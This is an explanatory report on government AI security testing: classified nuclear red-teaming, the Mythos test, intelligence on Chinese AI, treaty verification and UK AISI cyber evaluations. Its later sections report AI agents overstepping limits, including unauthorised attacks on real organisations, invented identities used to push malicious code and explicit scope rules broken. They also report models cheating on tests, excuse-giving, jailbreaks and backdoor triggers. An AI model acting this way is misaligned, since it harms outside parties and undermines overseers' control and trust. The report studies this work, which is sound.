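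Testers need security clearances, which governments grant after checking a person's background, and knowledge of the weapon or network involved. Few people have both, and in the United States they are spread across the government. CAISI draws on them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor set up in November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

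TRAINS covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members develop test methods together, write joint risk assessments and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. They can join CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback on them. The NSA was one of many founding members of the taskforce, which a civilian institute led. The NSA's director now determines the threshold of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model".

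A computer can mark multiple-choice questions, but for open-ended tasks, experts need to agree beforehand on what a good answer must contain. To measure uplift, they also need a comparison, such as how far similar people get with only a search engine. In a secret test, the marks may be as sensitive as the questions, because a weapons expert who confirms that a model's answer is right turns a plausible guess into reliable knowledge.

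This limits what officials can tell the developer. They could tell its engineers that the model had produced something it shouldn't have without saying what, but the engineers would struggle to fix the problem. They could get clearances for a few of the company's staff, but those staff couldn't explain to colleagues why they wanted a change. Or they could write a version of the findings that leaves out the secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, did this for Anthropic.

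### Nuclear secrets

Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, data on how to design, make or use nuclear weapons counts as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. People often call such information "born secret". In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and physicists outside the government might have worked out parts of the design themselves. If secrecy had depended on an official classifying each document, they could have published their ideas before any official had seen them.

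Under the rule, an AI company that wrote a very good test of nuclear weapons knowledge might create secrets it has no right to hold. A model that combined public facts into a correct detail of a weapon design might also create such a secret, on an ordinary commercial server. It is unclear how the law would treat that, and courts have hardly tested the rule even for people. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after others published similar material.

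So a company needs the government's help to find out whether its model is dangerous in this field. Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024. That October, President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. Axios reported on the Anthropic tests a month later, but neither partner disclosed the results.

After a year of red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that they used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into types much as a spam filter sorts email.

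To check the classifier, the partners needed conversations that both could see, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

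In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but the test included too few harmless prompts to support that conclusion. All of the classifier's errors were concerning prompts it missed, so a 5.2% miss rate and a 3.8% overall error rate imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. With a little over 300 prompts in total, that leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged as many as 3 or 4% of harmless conversations could still label 80 of them without a mistake.

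Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten of the ten concerning ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations, including discussions of Middle East news. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier was working well but gave no error rates for real traffic. Cases where people ask the same questions for different reasons will probably be the hardest. Axios'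 *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that providers can struggle to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the project is security theatre. She argues in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. She is right that a model cannot recite a document it has never seen. But Congress made nuclear information born secret because people might work it out without seeing any secret document, and a capable model might too. A model could also help by organising public material or correcting a user's mistakes. The NNSA spent a year testing whether Claude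 can do any of this to a dangerous degree, but without the results, outsiders cannot tell how much danger the classifier averts.

### Mythos and the classified systems

On 23 June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had used its Mythos model to test the agencies' own systems. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic worked with selected organisations to secure critical software. The official said that Mythos identified some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

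Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already given a much stronger account. At a hearing on 11 June, he said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

About a week later, social media users were claiming that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, had quoted Warner in an article and, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, said that the quotation was accurate but had lost its context, an authorised red-team exercise. Constantin (2026) also writes, in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, that the agencies were testing their own defences and nobody had broken in from outside.

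A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use. To exploit it, the attacker has to reach the flawed machine, find a method that works on it and get past any other protections. Many flaws never lead to a break-in, because the machine is out of reach or the flaw gives access to nothing important. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so an outsider would first need to find a way in, whereas a red team working for the network's owner may be given access.

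The official's account is safer to rely on, because the official claimed less and Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. But it comes from one anonymous person, who may have wanted to play down an embarrassing story. Both accounts could be true if Mythos found the flaws in hours and human testers then used them to get in. The Associated Press got no comment from the NSA or Anthropic, and Reuters got no immediate response from the White House or the Department of Defense (*Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems*, 2026).

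It is also unclear what Mythos attacked. Constantin writes that the agencies ran it against their own classified environments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* describes "highly specific simulated environmental conditions" in which Mythos worked alongside other tools. If the targets were copies with nobody defending them, the test was closer to Zero Energy than Warner implied. The article also dates the test to 11 June, a day before the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and presents it as missing context for the ban. But Warner spoke publicly about the test on 11 June, so it probably took place earlier.

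SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* notes that the NSA has not said what it found. Outsiders cannot work out how much Mythos added without knowing how many flaws there were, how serious they were and how long human testers would have taken to find them. That June, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking it to lift the ban, so they had a reason to play down the models' abilities. If they were right, other models might have found many of the same flaws, and the result would be stronger evidence about the networks' security than about Mythos. The test was useful to the agencies either way, because they could fix the flaws it found, or keep quiet about a flaw that foreign networks shared and use it.

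### Where secrecy adds little

The case for classified testing is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the law keeps the most important knowledge secret. It is weaker for biology. Governments hold secret records of old weapons programmes and intelligence on current ones, but scientists publish most of what they learn about pathogens, and no law makes biological knowledge secret from the moment it is created. If the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is practical skill, as some of the Institute for Security and Technology's respondents thought, researchers can measure much of that skill by watching volunteers do harmless procedures in an ordinary laboratory.

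Classified knowledge adds even less to tests for loss of control, which depend most on the developer's cooperation. To find out how long a model can work by itself, testers give it software or research tasks of increasing length and see where it fails. To test for deception, they compare what a model reports with what it did, or look for changes in its behaviour when it appears to be unobserved. No government has a body of secret knowledge about how AI models deceive people.

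Anthropic's failed test environments, for example, produced useful evidence that nobody needed a security clearance to gather. In another of the cases that Axios reported, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets instead and eventually broke into a real company's application. The case is evidence of how an agent may behave when something blocks its goal.

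Keeping deception tests private can help, because a model that has read about a test during training might recognise it and behave well only during the test. A safety institute can keep the details private without classifying them. Classification becomes necessary when an AI agent works inside a secret system. If an intelligence agency gives an agent access to its secret files, only people with clearances can check what the agent does with them.

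## What can intelligence agencies learn about AI development abroad?

American developers have let the American and British governments test their unreleased models. Chinese developers are unlikely to do the same, so officials depend on what Chinese companies publish and what intelligence agencies can discover to learn about AI development in China.

| What officials want to know | Most useful sources | What can stay hidden |
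|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and customs records | Small sites, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad |
| Unreleased models | Human sources, intercepted messages | Better algorithms, a model's use inside the company |
| Safety practice | Publications, former staff, tests of released models | Whether staff follow the published rules |
| Military use | Procurement notices, company records, intercepts | Secret projects, informal help |
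| Accidents | Insiders, intercepts, break-ins on other people's networks | Anything that harms nobody outside the laboratory |

### Chips, buildings and people

Computing capacity is the easiest part of AI development to measure from outside, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Researchers usually count them in "H100-equivalents", after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, because a building that holds 10,000 H100s can be quite small, and small buildings rarely have rows of cooling towers. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital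 or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies have better images and can combine them with other sources, so they can probably find smaller sites, but outsiders don't know how small.

Trade records help analysts work out who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Company and procurement records can also point to military links. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) names 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and finds that 88 have documented ties to the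 Chinese armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. Strider sells this kind of research, and a "tie" may be anything from a weapons contract to a shared investor.

Chip counts are a poor guide to how good a country's models are. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Chinese companies have partly compensated by using each chip more efficiently. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said it had cost $6 million to train. The release surprised investors, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

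A better algorithm is easy to hide because it may take up only a few pages and needs no new building. To learn about it before publication, an agency has to intercept the researchers' messages or recruit someone who knows, and then find specialists who can tell whether the idea works. Internal use of a model is nearly as easy to hide. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the effects on society could come later if an organisation used its AI only internally, for example to do AI research. Customers would not see that the company had a much stronger model.

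Human sources can also explain a government's intentions, which may be unclear from its public statements. A month after the American agencies wrote that China aims to lead in AI by 2030, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Both claims could be right if China wants to lead in factories and exports and cares less about who builds the most general model. An official in the right ministry might know China's aims, but would also have reasons to exaggerate and might know only that ministry's view.

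AI accidents may leave few traces. Swedish monitors detected radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident before the Soviet government admitted it had happened. But if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into foreign companies, the victims might mistake the intrusions for ordinary hacking from China.

### What section 4(e) of NSPM-11 asks for

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June 2026, deals mainly with American agencies' own use of AI. In its one paragraph on foreign AI, section 4(e), Trump directs the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of foreign AI technologies, their uses, and foreign AI governance and policies that threaten American national security, economic security and "strategic competitiveness".

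The order covers the whole "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines as chips and data centres, data, models, the security measures that protect them, and applications. This includes computing capacity, unreleased models and military use. Safety practice and accidents are less clearly included. The definition covers protecting a model from attackers but does not mention testing it for dangerous behaviour. The Director could treat safety practice and accidents as part of "governance", but the order does not require this.

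The Secretary of State must also develop a strategy for working with allies and partners, and for sharing the Director's findings with them "as appropriate". The paragraph doesn't specify which allies or how much to share with them, and it sets no deadline, although most of the nearby tasks are due within 90 or 120 days. Agencies often remove details from what they share to protect their sources, so an ally may receive a conclusion with little of the evidence behind it. The memorandum doesn't provide for warning China about a danger in a Chinese laboratory, though that might be the most useful warning to give if the danger were loss of control.

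### Testing the models that China releases

Much of what Americans know about Chinese AI comes from tests that involve no spying. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI has published a series of results.

| Published | Model and developer | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
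| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Eight capability benchmarks | 40% on a hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Nine capability benchmarks, plus tests of security and safeguards | Level with an American model released six months earlier |
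| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Joint cyber test with UK AISI | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

CAISI (2026) converted test scores into a gap in months by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The abilities and difficulties are chosen to best fit all the results. CAISI can then find the American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one and check when it came out. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With a gap that size, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

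DeepSeek's own figures indicate that V4 is only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them are not public. V4 scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public science test, but 44% against 78% on CAISI's private software test. This suggests that developers' favourite public tests overstate their models' abilities, whether because the answers leaked into training data or because the developers worked hardest on those skills.

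The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 3%, based on a public ranking called LiveBench. That is compatible with a lag of many months, because strong models all score near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's own results, V4 scored 96 or 97% on three mathematics contests where GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%. The lag may also be changing. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought it could reach nine months as the United States tightened export controls and cracked down on distillation.

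CAISI also tested how easily people could misuse the models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Others can check much of this work, because CAISI publishes its methods and error margins and most of its tests are public. This matters because readers might suspect bias, since CAISI's duties include securing American leadership and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI has also published results that don't suit that message, such as its May 2026 finding that DeepSeek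 V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI could do all this because the companies had published their models' weights. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website, and ran the model on the institute's own cloud servers. Anyone who can pay for the chips could do the same. The two institutes had less access when they tested Kimi K3, because Moonshot had launched the model but had not yet published its weights. They explain in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selective set of tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark and has a wide error margin.

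The weights of an unreleased model exist only on computers that its developer controls. To test the model, an agency would have to steal the weights or find an insider willing to run the test. It could more easily steal the developer's own test results, which might be more candid than its publicity. Without such intelligence, CAISI's "eight months" compares only the models the two countries have released, and is weak evidence about any that either keeps back.

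A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code only when it sees a particular phrase. Even with access to the released model, testers who don't know the phrase could run thousands of trials without triggering the insecure code, but a human source inside the company might tell an agency the phrase. The committee put some of its material in a classified annex.

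### Checking an international limit on AI

If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts such a treaty. Under the draft, the United States and China would use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance, and a joint technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. The draft borrows language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use "national technical means", such as satellites, and not to interfere with those of the other side.

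Intelligence can also help inspectors decide where to look, but it does not guarantee them access. Satellite images from the United States helped the International Atomic Energy Agency identify a problem in North Korea, and in 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites there. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI limit into three tasks: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, tracking every new chip, and finding the chips that are already hidden. They think the first two are feasible. Inspectors can put cameras and meters in a known building or shut it down, and officials can track new chips because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Finding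 hidden chips depends most on intelligence, and they expect this task to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

How well satellites can help enforce a treaty limit on AI training depends on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. An H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the lower limit in about a month, in a building that satellite analysts could easily mistake for something else. Even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the higher limit. They would draw about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellites are therefore much better suited to checking a loose limit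 than a strict one. Better algorithms would make cheating easier under either.

A state that tried hard could hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one exotic option. Cooling would be easy, and thermal sensors would probably miss the warm water unless it was shallow and calm. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Laying the power cables would also require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, which analysts can track. Teague and colleagues think a state that wanted to cheat would more likely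 choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

Arms control offers only a partial model for monitoring AI development abroad. A missile silo is large, fixed and built for one purpose, so analysts who find one know what it is for. AI chips can run a chatbot one week and train a forbidden model the next. Newly published algorithms can let the same chips produce more powerful models, and those models, unlike missiles, can be copied onto a hard drive. Even for missiles, satellites could not count the warheads inside, so later treaties added inspections on the ground. Nuclear safeguards are a closer match in one respect, because uranium enrichment, like chip-making, needs specialised equipment that few companies supply. But nuclear inspectors can weigh the dangerous material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives their target as roughly a 90% chance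 of detecting a significant diversion, and nobody has worked out what would count as a "significant" quantity of AI.

### Does better intelligence calm a race?

The hopeful argument is that countries race partly because they fear the worst about each other. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow AI development by no more than their lead over China. On that view, the United States needs a reliable measure of its lead before it can slow down safely. If an intelligence agency showed that the lead was large, the country could proceed more cautiously.

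Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a measurement would do this. She notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or winning. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks many of them mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture.

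Accurate information could also make a race worse. A laboratory that learns it is narrowly behind has a strong reason to cut its safety work, because a few weeks might decide the outcome. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, cited a measured American lead of six to nine months to argue for speed, saying that "every month counts". NSPM-11 calls for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", so the officials who receive the new intelligence already have instructions to stay ahead.

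The "missile gap" of the late 1950s partly supports both arguments. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Analysts had little evidence of missiles in the field, so they relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The episode involved all the mistakes Qian describes, including treating a single example, Sputnik, as representative of the whole Soviet effort.

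Photographs from secret U-2 flights showed no sign of a large Soviet missile force, and President Eisenhower resisted demands for a much bigger American one. This is the best evidence for the calming effect. But the U-2s had covered only part of the country, and he could not reveal the flights to win the argument in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. By September 1961, with new satellite photographs and help from a Soviet officer spying for the West, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the United States was well ahead.

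The Kennedy administration continued its build-up even after the correction, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. When an American official announced the true balance in October 1961, Khrushchev learned that his bluff had failed. Some historians think this helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the next year. The Soviet Union then built a large missile force. Satellites helped limit the arms race only in 1972, when both governments wanted a limit and could use photographs to check it.

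Secrecy can explain why the U-2 photographs did not calm American voters, but CAISI publishes its results and they still have not calmed Washington. Some of the remaining fear is about things no published test covers, such as an unreleased model or a better algorithm. Satellite photographs in 1961 could show that hundreds of expected Soviet missiles did not exist, but photographs cannot rule out a secret algorithm. To offer the same reassurance, intelligence agencies would need very good human sources in Chinese laboratories, and they might still miss such an algorithm.

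## What do safety institutes do that intelligence agencies do not?

Safety institutes give each new AI model the same tasks, change one condition at a time, and publish enough of the method for outsiders to check the result. An intelligence agency that intercepts a message, by contrast, cannot ask the sender to write it again under slightly different conditions. Safety institutes also research ways to keep AI systems under control, and they compare methods with institutes in other countries.

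### Staff and money

UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). It reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for it, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

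CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Obernolte's committee that good testers are hard to recruit because companies pay them much more. CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but one model can go through several, so the count doesn't show that CAISI is busier than its British counterpart.

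### Tests that others can repeat

Many of UK AISI's cyber tests are short tasks that each need one skill. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. To test longer attacks, the institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps together.

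Scores from different rounds of testing are easy to misread. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a later AISI comparison, in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the expert tasks in an advanced set and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Comparing GPT-5.5's score with the earlier 73% would reverse the order of the two models. The gap of about three points in the later comparison is too small to mean much anyway.

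A model can answer correctly without showing the skill the task is meant to test. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had examined tried to cheat on its cyber tasks, by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did as well as check its score. The record of a single run can fill thousands of pages, so the institute has released software for searching these records.

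Institutes also test models' safeguards by attacking them. UK AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, and time how long it takes to find one. Between one generation of models and the next, the time rose from minutes to several hours, which the department called a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. Two months after publishing that figure, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time a human team needs may therefore soon be a poor guide to how well a safeguard works.

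One proposed safeguard for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release, is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for models of proteins, but that further training might undo it. A developer deciding whether to publish weights would need to know this, and could not have learned it from intelligence on hostile groups.

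### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

UK AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates people would need 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave each model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

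Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, twice the rate of the version tested a month earlier. Ten attempts are very few, and if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time.

The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes this range as a simulation of an industrial control system, so it resembles the control-room half of an attack on a power grid more closely than Zero Energy does. The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing, so its failure is little evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment.

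These results are good evidence that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has been given access, but much weaker evidence about what a criminal or a hostile state could do with the model. The ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. An attacker using a commercial model would also have to get past the developer's safeguards, break into the network and avoid detection. But an expert attacker could guide the model when it got stuck, and the model had no such help in UK AISI's tests.

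UK AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The two Astra models proved that prediction wrong.

### 122 runs with live internet access

The models in The Last Ones were following instructions, but in July 2026 UK AISI found out, largely by accident, what some models do without being told to. It was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models 122 times in total. It had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools.

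AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused harm. The activity began on 25 July, but the institute didn't notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Its staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

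Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. As recently as December 2025, when the UK government announced the institute's first trends report, it had said that no model in the institute's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

The incident is hard to turn into a rate. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine runs, or 21% of the total, but these were not separate decisions to break the rules. One agent left messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

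UK AISI had also made mistakes. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI points out in its own account that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

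The incident is evidence about loss of control, but it adds little to what officials know about hostile use. A criminal who wanted to deceive a software maintainer would order the model to do it, so whether the model would do it unprompted would hardly matter.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks

The institute studied this behaviour in an experiment based on the accident, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a model to write 100 scenarios. Each put the tested model in the middle of a hard hacking challenge where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left open by mistake. Other AI models simulated the outside world, including the websites and the human maintainers, so nothing real was at risk.

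The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested before release with OpenAI's cyber filters off, did so in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished trying, so the true rates in these scenarios could be higher.

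A simulation also let the researchers test the effect of a single sentence. They added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early tests. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clearer instructions evidently help a great deal, but in those four runs the model broke an unambiguous rule.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the older models never asked. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written the reply.

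The researchers designed the scenarios to bring the behaviour out, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would do this at work. Astra may also have attacked more readily because it suspected that the targets were fake. It sometimes gave this as its reason, and it did find real flaws in the simulation, but it also cited flaws that weren't there. In one run it decided that a string was synthetic because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it actually had 64. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may have been offering an excuse rather than its reason, and they found cases where it attacked a target it had described as probably real.

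In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI concludes that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since UK AISI looked at one narrow kind of violation and OpenAI averaged over many. Still, a government with only the company's summary would have believed that the newer model was simply better behaved.

This study also involves no human adversary, so its main lesson for intelligence agencies is that a foreign government may not be behind an intrusion by a company's AI agent.

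### Research on control and alignment

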